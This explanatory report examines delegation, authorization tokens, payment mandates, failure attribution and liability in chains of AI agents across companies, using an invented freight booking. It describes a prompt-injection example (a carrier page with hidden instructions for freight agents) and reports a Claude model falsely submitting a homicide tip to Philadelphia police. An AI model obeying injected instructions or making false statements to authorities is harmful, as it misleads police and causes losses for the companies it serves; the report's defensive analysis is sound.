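The usual credential is an access token, which a program presents to a service to show what it may do there. Most such tokens follow a standard called OAuth. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that anyone who has let an app read their calendar without giving it their password has probably used OAuth. An authorization server checks the request and issues the token, which typically contains the user's name, the service that should accept it, an expiry time and a scope. The scope is a short list of permitted actions, such as "read calendar".

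If an agent reuses its user's token, the service can't tell the two apart. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because a web page told it to. The company's logs record this as a legitimate export by an employee. According to Darinor, the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, recommended in October 2025 that agents stop impersonating users and act under delegated authority instead. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6% ran agents on shared keys, and the rest let them inherit employees' credentials.

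The technical means of delegation has existed since January 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, published RFC 8693. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can trade one token for another. If the sourcing company's agent B wants to pass the manufacturer's order to the freight broker's agent C, the exchange works like this:

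1. B receives a token from A that represents the manufacturer's authority.
2. B sends this token to an authorization server, along with a second token that proves B's own identity, and names C as the service it wants to use.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides, under its own policy, what B may do at C.
4. The server issues a new token for use at C, which identifies both the manufacturer and B.

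If B sends only the first token, the server can issue only an impersonating token, so C will see the manufacturer but not B. Even if B sends both, the server can still issue a token that doesn't name both parties.

### The freight chain in one token

Suppose all four companies accept the same authorization server, and each agent exchanges its token before passing on the order. When C asks D to make the booking, C's token might contain this:

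```json
{
  "iss": "shared-authorization-server",
  "sub": "manufacturer",
  "aud": "shipping-line-agent-D",
  "scope": "book-freight",
  "act": {
    "sub": "freight-broker-agent-C",
    "act": {
      "sub": "sourcing-company-agent-B",
      "act": {
        "sub": "purchasing-agent-A"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first "sub" (subject) is the party whose authority the agents are using, and "aud" (audience) is the agent that should accept the token. Each "act" (actor) entry identifies an agent acting for the manufacturer. The outermost entry is C, which is making the current request, and the innermost is A, which acted first.

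D is not allowed to use most of this record, even though it appears to cover the whole chain. Under the standard, a service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the top-level entries and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". D can therefore refuse the order because it doesn't trust C, or because the scope doesn't cover freight. If the shipping line has blacklisted the sourcing company, its software can read B's name in the token but must not refuse access because of it.

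This rule differs from the approach in banking, where FATF wants payment messages to name nested banks so that the correspondent can act on the names. The rule still has some logic, because Jones and colleagues deliberately left open how the parties come to trust one another, and their standard has no procedure for verifying the earlier names. A service that relied on those names could turn away an honest customer because somebody had invented an entry.

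The token also lacks the $10,000 ceiling, because an ordinary scope such as "book-freight" has no room for a price, although a later OAuth extension allows more detailed entries. If the manufacturer withdraws A's authority, C's token may keep working until it expires, because an exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. Some systems pass cancellations along, but the standard doesn't require it.

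### A ceiling that nobody can raise

Scope attenuation is the rule that each hop may pass on no more authority than it received. Token exchange allows attenuation but does not enforce it, because the authorization server decides how broad each new token is. Some capability tokens, which contain the authority itself as well as the holder's right to use it, enforce the rule mathematically. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses two kinds, macaroons and Biscuit tokens. Any holder of either kind can add restrictions that later holders cannot remove.

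A macaroon does this with a chain of codes. The issuer has a secret key *k* and uses a function, HMAC, whose output nobody can feasibly reverse:

- *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, first restriction)
- *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, second restriction)

Each holder passes on the full list of restrictions but only the latest code. An agent with *s*₂ can add a third restriction by computing *s*₃. It can't delete the second restriction, because that would require *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. The service that finally receives the token uses *k* to recompute the codes, and rejects the token if the last code doesn't match the one it received.

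In a chain of separate companies, the manufacturer would not want to give the shipping line its secret key. Biscuit tokens suit this case better because a service can verify them with a public key, without contacting the issuer.

If the manufacturer had used such a token for the freight order, the agents might have added restrictions like these:

| Who adds it | Restriction | Highest price that passes |
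|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Freight for this order, at most $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A | Delivery to the port nearest the factory | $10,000 |
| B | At most $9,500, to leave room for other costs | $9,500 |
| C | At most $14,000 | $9,500 |

C's restriction has no effect, because a booking must satisfy all four. The effective ceiling is the lowest figure on the list.

The $14,000 booking had four possible explanations, and the token would deal with two of them. If B left the limit out when it rewrote the request, the limit would still be in the token. If C treated the limit as a target, a booking above it would still fail. But if A wrote the limit in a free-text note instead of the token, D would have nothing to check. And if D saw the limit and booked anyway, the token could not stop it, because D does the checking. The shipping line also earns more from a $14,000 booking than from a $10,000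 one, so it is not the ideal party to enforce the limit.

### Permitted but harmful acts

A token with a price limit would still allow the $9,500 booking to the wrong port. The manufacturer can add restrictions on the port, as A does in the table, and on the date, the type of container and the carrier's safety record, but the list will still miss something. Two bookings of $9,000 would also pass the price limit unless someone keeps a running total.

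An attacker can exploit this without stealing a token. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a carrier's web page might contain hidden instructions for freight agents to choose that carrier at any permitted price. C's token is valid both before and after C reads the page, so checking the token alone would not reveal the attack.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a signature can prove that the holder of a certain key approved a delegation, but not that a person understood and intended the booking that followed, because a language model chose the steps in between. They conclude that more cryptography won't solve this problem, and that consequential actions need a human decision or a formal proof that the action falls within the original instruction. For an irrevocable booking of several thousand dollars, asking a human seems more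 practical.

Somebody also has to turn the manufacturer's order into restrictions. People tend to ask for "reliable delivery at a sensible price", which no service can check. A language model could translate such a request into precise limits, but then the agent may be writing the rules that govern it, and a manipulated prompt could make those rules looser.

Even precise limits can be ambiguous when companies define terms differently. If the manufacturer's $10,000 limit includes port fees and the shipping line's "freight" price doesn't, D could honestly approve a $9,800 booking that ultimately costs $10,600. Otsuka and colleagues blame this lack of shared vocabulary, along with the absence of a widely used token format, for the difficulty of enforcing scope attenuation in practice.

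### What A2A and MCP carry

Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, address, skills and sign-in requirements. A signature on the card can show that nobody has altered it, but the agent's operator writes the card, and no outsider has to confirm the contents. The card resembles the questionnaires that respondent banks fill in about themselves.

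B's card might help A decide whether to hire B, but it doesn't identify the broker B will use. A2A leaves authority to other protocols, so a series of A2A calls does not by itself produce a record of who authorised what.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Its 28 July 2026 revision uses OAuth tokens and tightens several checks, including one that ties a token to the server it is meant for. It also has a "step-up" procedure, in which an agent starts with narrow permissions and must ask for more when a task needs them. This is sensible for the freight order because C could search for prices freely and would need fresh permission only to book.

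But MCP governs only the hop between a client and a server, according to Surapani and colleagues. It cannot narrow authority over several hops or preserve the identity of the original principal. Even a single deployment can be complicated. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists a user, a host application, clients, servers, authorization servers and the databases or other services behind them, which may belong to several organisations.

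### AP2's signed purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the most about what a person agreed to. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers the money, and the firms that handle the payment check it.

If a person is present, they see the final purchase and sign for exactly that. If nobody will be present, the person signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits instead of a particular purchase. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for the purchase it has chosen. Suppose A buys the freight directly from the shipping line:

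1. A drafts the limits, including the $10,000 ceiling, and a "trusted surface" shows them to a manager at the manufacturer. This screen must run on ordinary code and not on a language model.
2. The manager approves the limits and signs the open mandates, which contain A's public key. The manager can then leave.
3. A finds an offer, and the shipping line signs its terms.
4. A signs the closed mandates with its own key. Digital fingerprints tie these to the shipping line's offer and to the manager's limits.
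5. The credential provider, which holds the manufacturer's payment details, checks the signatures and the limits. It releases a payment token only if everything matches.
6. The shipping line checks the purchase against the manager's limits, its payment processor checks the payment, and both issue receipts.

A $14,000 booking fails at the fifth step. AP2 doesn't rely on the shipping line alone to enforce the ceiling, because the shipping line may have a reason to overlook it and the credential provider doesn't.

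AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. If A is tricked or chooses badly, the limits cap the loss. They can also include a list of acceptable sellers and a total budget, which would stop the two $9,000 bookings. A seller that isn't sure it can meet the buyer's needs can require the person to return and confirm.

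Small inconsistencies could still defeat these checks. The documentation defines the maximum price in cents, so $10,000 should appear as 1,000,000, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If two companies read the number differently, the ceiling could be a hundred times too high or too low. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, warns of a similar problem on a larger scale, in which incompatible payment systems have different definitions of consent.

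AP2 has a bigger limitation for the original chain, because delegation from one shopping agent to another is "outside the scope of the current specification". The open mandates contain A's key, so B and C can't use them to complete the purchase. The manufacturer could use this restriction to its advantage by letting B and C look for offers while only A can sign. No agent unknown to the manufacturer could then commit its money, but the sourcing company would have to reveal which carrier it had found.

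Later versions of AP2 may cover agent-to-agent delegation. Google has contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on agent payments.

### Can anyone prove who authorised the fourth hop?

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues claimed that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which human authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth hop. D's booking is at the fourth hop, so if they are right, the manufacturer could not prove what it had authorised D to do, and D could not verify it.

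A token with nested actors can easily list four hops, but proving that the list is true is difficult. This is less of a problem inside one company, which can reconstruct the chain from its own records if every exchange goes through its own authorization server. Surapani and colleagues' September review similarly finds that existing methods identify the responsible parties fairly well within one organisation but fail at its boundary.

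The claim is better supported for chains between companies. Surapani and colleagues found no documented example of such a chain in the literature they reviewed, so they built an illustrative one from the published protocols. Each company in it could verify only its immediate neighbour, and the design met none of the study's seven requirements, which include narrowing authority at each hop and keeping a reliable audit trail. The exercise shows gaps in the protocols, but it can't rule out that some companies have filled them with private arrangements.

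Researchers have designed protocols that would supply more of the proof. In one, Human Delegation Provenance, the system records the human's authorisation at the start, and each agent adds a signed entry when it delegates. Anyone with the issuer's public key can then check the chain. Another, the Agent Identity Protocol, also narrows the authority at each delegation. Surapani and colleagues place this second type of protocol between a concept and a prototype.

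Formal standards are further behind. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving and validating a delegation path, which they say the 2020 standard lacks. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to describe delegated agents in different kinds of token. Both are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals, not standards, and the June version of the first expires on 17 December 2026.

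AIMS, a broader draft, covers agents' identities, delegation and audit trails. When Otsuka and colleagues examined it, its security section still read "TODO Security". A fourth version was out by July, but no IETF working group had adopted the draft by mid-August.

The OpenID Foundation's proposals work best for a single step of delegation. The token identifies the user and the agent in separate fields, and the user can approve a request by phone while the agent waits. Otsuka and colleagues object that people can't keep up with the number of requests agents would generate. This is a good objection to requiring approval for every action, but a much weaker one to requiring it for an occasional $10,000 booking.

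The US standards agency, NIST, issued a concept paper in February 2026 that named five areas for work on agent identity but gave no implementation instructions. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) then argued for a strong identity foundation for agents. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covered design principles.

The subject was still unsettled at the end of the year. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes agent identification as a recurring theme of the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which included an exploratory session on tracing delegation. None of this later work contradicts the April claim as it applies to chains that span more than one company.

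### Logs that don't match

Without a verifiable chain, the manufacturer would have to reconstruct events from four companies' logs. A's log might refer to purchase order 881, B's to job 20 and C's to a shipment number, and their times might be in different time zones. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard that ensures such logs are consistent, use compatible formats or refer to one another. One company might also have deleted its log before the dispute began.

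A shared reference number that each agent passes on with the order would solve part of the problem. It would help more if each company also signed for the instructions it received. A signed receipt from B that included the $10,000 limit, and one from C that didn't, would show where the limit disappeared, although the cause of a failure is often harder to find. AP2's receipts do something similar for a single purchase, but its specification doesn't settle how long companies must keep them or how the other side can obtain them.

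Companies can make logs tamper-evident by including in each entry a fingerprint of the one before, so that if anyone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. This protects an entry only after a company has written it, so an entry that was false when written stays false, as a false name in a payment message does.

Many organisations lack good records even of their own agents. In the survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of communications between agents. In another, which Surapani and colleagues cite, 28% said they could trace agents' actions to a responsible human in all their systems. Both figures are self-reported, so the true shares may be lower.

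### The cost of revealing the chain

A complete chain would show the shipping line which manufacturer needs the parts, which sourcing company it uses and which broker that company uses. The shipping line could then approach the manufacturer directly, or charge more because it knows the order is urgent. So B and C have a commercial reason to keep their names out of the token.

The 2020 standard recommends including as little data as necessary, and allows a pseudonym in place of the user's name. Prasad and colleagues offer six versions of their proposal that disclose different amounts. In the most open version, each recipient sees the whole chain, while in others it sees only part of the chain or only the current actor. If D sees only C, the sourcing company keeps its secret, but D can't tell whether a firm it has blacklisted is behind the order. A correspondent bank that can't see a nested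 bank has the same problem.

People's privacy is at risk as well as companies'. Flanagan asks what identifying an agent reveals about the person it acts for. A full record of an agent's work might contain medical or legal information, including about people who never used the agent. Surapani and colleagues note that showing such a record to an auditor could break the privacy rules the audit is meant to check.

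Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually reduce this conflict by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. C could prove, for example, that everyone in the chain was on D's approved list without naming them. The technique is well established for single credentials, but it is much harder to apply to a chain with several issuers and limits written in ordinary language. Otsuka and colleagues add that the checks leave a record of when each agent sought verification and from whom, which could reveal a good deal about how the companies work together even if D never learns B's name.

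## Finding which agent caused a failure

If the manufacturer obtains every log in the freight chain, it can see that B rewrote the order without the $10,000 ceiling, that C passed it on without asking about price, and that D booked at $14,000. It still can't tell from the logs which of these caused the overspend, because that depends on what would have happened if one of the agents had acted differently.

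Since 2025, researchers have tested how well AI models can use a log to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. The best recent scores on the original test are about 72% for the right agent and 53% for the exact step. Those tests use systems with a single shared log, which a chain of four companies doesn't have.

### The first test, in 2025

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset of 184 logs, Who&When. Human experts read the logs and labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to find the same agent and step in three ways:

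- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names both.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step that it judges to be the decisive mistake.
- Binary search: the model picks the half of the log that contains the mistake, then half of that half, until one step remains.

The best scores were 53.5% for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step, so a developer who relied on the model would have looked at the wrong step about six times out of seven.

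The agent is easier to identify than the faulty message because an agent may act several times in one log, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. If B sends five messages and only the third drops the ceiling, a model that picks any of the five still gets the agent right. With the agent's name alone, the manufacturer might know which company to complain to, but the sourcing company couldn't repair B.

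### Mistakes that surface late

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) works through a Who&When failure in which the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent overlooked that film and counted the one below it, *Wonder Woman 1984*, in the top ten. The system answered five instead of six at step 19, but the mistake was at step 16, and a reader can find it only by going back to the table.

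*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) finds that the decisive mistakes in the Who&When dataset tend to come early in the run. Symptoms commonly appear late, so a model looking for the mistake often has to search through many later steps that only build on it.

An omission is harder to spot than a misread table. "Arrange delivery by the 15th" is a sensible order, so nothing in C's log would look wrong. The missing ceiling shows up only if someone compares B's message with A's. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which studies how a single agent manages its context, distinguishes missing information from degraded or buried information. B might leave the ceiling out, change it to "keep costs reasonable", or put it on page nine of an attachment. D could make the same $14,000 booking in all three cases, but each needs a different fix.

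### Would a correction have changed the result?

Who&When bases its labels on a counterfactual test of whether correcting a step would have changed the result. We can apply this test to the freight booking by assuming that the shipping line also had a $9,600 sailing that would have arrived in time, and that D would have chosen it if D had known about the ceiling.

If B had passed on the ceiling and every other agent had behaved as before, C would have forwarded it and D would have booked the $9,600 sailing. B's omission therefore passes the test. C's failure to ask for a price limit passes too. If B's message had stayed the same but C had asked for a limit before ordering, B would have checked A's order and replied "$10,000", and D would again have booked at $9,600. The overspend required both failures, so we can't choose between them with this test alone.

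The usual tie-break is to choose the earliest mistake, which is B's. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the run as recoverable if a later agent has the explicit job of catching such mistakes, and attributes the failure to that agent if it misses its chance. If the broker had agreed to check every order for a price limit, the answer under this rule would be C. Two benchmarks could therefore have different correct answers for the same log.

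Chen and colleagues' rule suits the freight chain better, because a regulator, or anyone applying a contract, would also look at who was supposed to check. But the rule works only if somebody has assigned that job. D could also have prevented the overspend by asking a question, and A could have done so by requiring approval for anything irrevocable. Without a prior view of who should have asked, anyone applying the rule would have to blame every agent that could have stopped the booking.

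The test can also fail to blame anyone. Suppose D ignores price limits altogether.

| Correction | Price if D obeys limits | Price if D ignores limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| B passes on the ceiling | $9,600 | $14,000 |
| C asks for a limit | $9,600 | $14,000 |
| Only D's fault is repaired | No fault to repair | $14,000, since no limit reaches D |
| B passes on the ceiling and D's fault is repaired | No fault to repair | $9,600 |

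In the right-hand column, correcting B, C or D alone doesn't change the price, so no step is decisive, although B and D each plainly made a mistake. A benchmark with one correct answer per failure can't represent this. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several causes per failure and requires the model to explain each and give the action the agent should have taken instead.

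Allowing several answers creates a scoring problem, because a model can blame every agent. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested this by naming every agent on a benchmark that asks for the full set of faulty ones. This scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 50.0%. When the set had to be exactly right, naming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Even a correct set would not determine how to divide the $4,000 among its members, which separate proposals address.

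### Rerunning the agents

The freight example assumes that everyone knows what D would have done. With real agents, someone has to guess or run the experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that guessing isn't enough. A model reading a finished log can detect that a price ceiling was dropped before an expensive booking, but it can't determine whether the omission caused the booking. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment before the suspected mistake, change only the agent's input, and let the run continue.

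Language models don't always respond to the same message in the same way, so one rerun proves little. Suppose the four companies restore the moment when C receives B's message and run the chain 20 times with the ceiling and 20 times without. If D stays within $10,000 in 18 runs with the ceiling and 4 without, passing on the ceiling raises the success rate from 20% to 90%. That is strong evidence that the omission mattered, though it doesn't prove that this particular booking would have gone well.

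Restoring a run to an earlier moment is also harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved files left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original run.

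The final grade was the same in every run, so it is unclear how much such differences matter in practice. But someone who checked only that the copies matched one another would have trusted a faulty replay. None of the replay methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reports how closely its replays match the original.

A rerun that succeeds may not have corrected the original cause either. *ReplayRCA* (2026) gives credit for a diagnosis that leads to a working fix, whether or not it identifies the earliest cause. In the freight chain, D's operator could make D ask the manufacturer directly before any booking above $5,000. This would prevent the overspend no matter who failed to pass on the ceiling. That fix would satisfy an engineer, but it is of very little help in deciding who should pay for the overspend.

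The manufacturer faces much larger practical obstacles. It can rerun A but has no access to B, C or D. If the shipping line reran D outside a test environment, D might make another irrevocable booking. Freight prices will have changed since the first booking, and a company that rents its model may be unable to reproduce the earlier behaviour exactly. Companies that want such evidence would have to agree beforehand to save their agents' states and provide a test version of the booking system.

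### Scores in 2026

Deng and colleagues have the strongest results on Who&When among these studies. Their method, DeFA, first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each one's information came from and what later agents did with it, and uses a model to choose the decisive mistake. The model must assess whether a correct alternative was available at that point and would have made the task succeed. DeFA doesn't run the alternative, so Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection applies.

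Better models explain only part of the improvement since 2025, and how a model searches the log seems to matter at least as much. Three recent models still found the right step in only 15–18% of cases when Deng and colleagues gave them the whole log at once. The same models reached 32–38% with binary search and 49–53% with DeFA.

Two newer benchmarks use different kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three agent systems and recorded each agent's inputs, which Who&When mostly lacks, as well as its outputs. Their best method also reruns the system to test suspected causes. The second benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, is much larger, with 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), Liu and colleagues built it by taking successful runs, inserting one error into each, and keeping only the runs that then failed. They therefore know which step caused each failure without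 having to infer it.

| Test | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original 2025 result | 184, natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 184, natural | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | 220, natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro sample, Deng and colleagues | 300, inserted (89 for the agent score) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The 80% in the last row is probably too optimistic for real failures, because an inserted error can leave traces unrelated to what went wrong. Xu and Gao found an extreme case in the part of Who&When Pro that uses ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, ignoring its content, found the error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that the researchers trained on these labels scored almost 100%,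 but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when reasoning also appeared after the error.

Models without that training lost at most 9 points, so this trick is unlikely to explain the score of DeFA, which uses off-the-shelf models. But inserted errors can be easier to recognise in general. On the AFTraj benchmark, Xu and Gao used a simple word-counting classifier that read one step at a time. It found 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The manufacturer's problem is a natural failure, so the Who&When scores are the better guide.

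Training on artificial errors can still help. In *AgenTracer*, a small model trained on inserted faults and reruns outperformed much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. That test used natural failures, so the model can't have relied only on signs that a fault had been inserted.

Most of these scores would be lower in a dispute between companies. Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system from their logs, which left roughly what an outsider might get. Accuracy in identifying the agent dropped from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step dropped from 30% to 17%. They also judged that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records only outputs, can't be attributed reliably. The manufacturer has even less information, since it holds only A's log and a confirmation for $14,000.

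It is easier to find which agent caused a failure when the correct result is known. Without the correct answer to the task, the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' best method fell to 60.6% for identifying the agent and 27.6% for identifying the step. *BLADE* (2026) also withholds the answer, and removes hidden data that would reveal where researchers had inserted an error. The manufacturer knows that $14,000 breaks a $10,000 limit, but if it complains that the agents chose a mediocre carrier, it may have no correct answer to compare their choice with.

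Human labels are imperfect too. Before Chen and colleagues' experts discussed their disagreements, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since experts with complete logs don't always agree, nobody should expect an automated verdict on the exact step to settle a dispute over money.

### How much of the chain can an auditor recover?

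No one can test B's part in the booking without knowing that B was involved. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a record reveals who was involved. Both trace the chain from the agent that carried out an action back to the principal. *Attribution completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the record reveals the whole chain. *Attribution chain depth* is the average number of parties an auditor can recover before the first gap.

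Here is an invented log of ten actions in the freight chain. Chain length is the number of parties, so D's four-hop booking has a length of five: D, C, B, A and the manufacturer.

| Actions | True length of each chain | Parties recovered for each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 supplier searches by A | 2 | 2 |
| 2 quote requests by B | 3 | 3 |
| 1 rewritten order by B | 3 | 1 |
| 2 price searches by C | 4 | 2 |
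| 1 availability check and 1 booking by D | 5 | 2 |

An auditor can recover the whole chain for A's three searches and B's two quote requests:

- Attribution completeness = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%
- Attribution chain depth = (3×2 + 2×3 + 1×1 + 2×2 + 2×2) ÷ 10 = 21 ÷ 10 = 2.1 parties

The true chains average 3.3 parties, so the record omits more than a third of their length. It also omits the part that matters most, since the disputed booking can be traced back from D only as far as C. If the auditor knew about D, A and the manufacturer but not C, the recovered depth for the booking would be only 1, because the count ends at the first gap.

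Neither figure is safe to use alone. Suppose A makes ten more searches, all fully recorded. Completeness rises to 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, and depth falls slightly to 41 ÷ 20, or 2.05, but the booking is as hard to trace as before. A company could make itself look good by logging more easy actions to raise its completeness, so it would be better to report both measures separately for irrevocable actions and for chains that involve more than one company.

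Calculating either measure also requires knowing the true chain, which is easy in a test but often impossible in a dispute. Even a score of 100% would only identify the parties, without showing whether B's omission or C's silence raised the price.

Current tools are best at identifying the agents closest to the action that caused the failure. Nian and colleagues describe a checkpoint that inspects each action before it happens and signs a record of it, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The checkpoint identifies the agent that acted but captures only part of the delegation chain behind it. A credential that lists earlier agents could identify some of the others, if the companies involved are willing to name them.

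If the logs are gone, the text the agents wrote may still hold some evidence. Nian and colleagues also describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that an auditor with the right key can detect. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of the text to the right agent. With all the agents' names removed from the text, it was right only 22–24% of the time, against 0–4% for other methods. The team built both tools itself, and this one works only if the agents' operators set it up in advance. It could show that B wrote a particular sentence, but it can't recover a price limit that B never wrote down.

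### A false tip that took 81 days to report

Nian and colleagues also measure audit detection latency, the time from a violation until the record contains enough to reveal it. By this definition, a complete log that nobody reads has almost no latency, so a company should also track how long it takes to notice a problem and tell the people affected.

An incident in Philadelphia shows how long that can be. A Claude model filled in a tip form on a police website about unsolved murders, falsely writing, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). It submitted the form on 18 July, and the tip went to spam (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). Anthropic reported the incident in October 2026, along with other unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites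 during evaluations and internal use.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after it was sent. Fortune (2026) reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The case is evidence of slow detection, but it doesn't show how hard it is to trace a long chain, because Anthropic both made and ran the model and so didn't need to reconstruct handovers between companies. In the freight chain, a similar delay could make it impossible to tell which agent caused the failure. If the broker deletes its logs after 60 days and the manufacturer first complains on day 81, nobody can check whether C ever received the ceiling.

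## Proposals for dividing responsibility along a chain

Even if the four companies in the freight chain agree that B dropped the $10,000 ceiling and that C didn't ask about it, they still need a rule for who pays the extra $4,000. Three designs from 2026 each offer a rule. A liability firebreak makes a single company answer for everything after it in the chain. Accountability weights give each agent a percentage of the responsibility. The RAILS protocol turns every handover into a separate signed contract.

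The usual rule today is simpler. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined terms of service and found that they treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act and hold users responsible for the output, however much the agent did by itself. Under such terms, the manufacturer would probably have no claim against the company that supplied A. The rule is clear, but the manufacturer never chose C or D and may not know that they exist.

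### How responsibility drains away

Each company in the chain has a reasonable excuse. The manufacturer wanted parts and didn't intend to run up a $14,000 bill. The sourcing company set up B but didn't pick the carrier. The broker sent on the order it received, the shipping line filled it, and the developer of the model behind B never saw it. Every company is responsible, but too little for it to matter, which Giessler (2026) calls "responsibility evaporation", a term credited to the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

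A paper in the journal *Digital Society* describes a similar "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an agent workflow, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs, and that it is spread across owners, users and designers when one agent's actions trigger another's.

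In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) add that agents can act faster than people can intervene, and that existing legal and ethical norms don't fit such failures. They also object to the word "autonomous". If an agent deletes a company's live system, people chose the agent's permissions, training and deployment, even though calling the act autonomous seems to explain it. In the freight chain, somebody at the sourcing company let B rewrite orders without checking that the limits were kept.

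### A firebreak at the sourcing company

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a person can reasonably audit an agent several hops away. They propose liability firebreaks, which are points fixed by contract where an agent must do one of two things:

- accept full liability for everything downstream, in effect insuring the user against the sub-agents' failures;
- stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority.

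An AI agent normally has no money of its own, so its operator would have to accept the liability. If the contract puts a firebreak at B and the sourcing company accepts, the company owes the manufacturer $4,000 whether B, C or D made the mistake, and can then try to recover the money from the broker. The manufacturer doesn't have to prove which agent was at fault, which is a great advantage while automated methods still fail to identify the decisive step in nearly half of cases.

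Full liability also gives the sourcing company a reason to check. Suppose one order in 50 goes wrong at a cost of $4,000, and a $20 check on each order would reduce the rate to one in 200. The company would then avoid an average of $60 in losses for each $20 check.

| Sourcing company's liability | Expected cost per order, no check | Expected cost per order, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Capped at its $300 fee | $6.00 | $21.50 |
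| Full $4,000 | $80.00 | $40.00 |

Under the cap, the company saves money by not checking, and the manufacturer bears most of each loss. If the company were fully liable, it would save $40 an order by checking. It would presumably raise its price to cover the remaining $40, but in return the manufacturer would get the checks and would no longer bear most of each loss.

If the sourcing company prefers to ask for fresh authority, it could ask before B hires C, but the manufacturer would then see only a broker's name and no price. If it asked just before D made the irrevocable booking, the manager would see the $14,000 price and could refuse. A firebreak is therefore more useful right before the irrevocable act than at the border between two companies.

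It is less clear who bears liability once the manager approves. If approval moves liability back to the manufacturer, the sourcing company has a reason to request approval for everything. A manufacturer that places 40 orders a day, each crossing three company borders, could receive 120 requests daily. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger, which they call alarm fatigue, and want systems to interrupt people only when a task is critical or uncertain.

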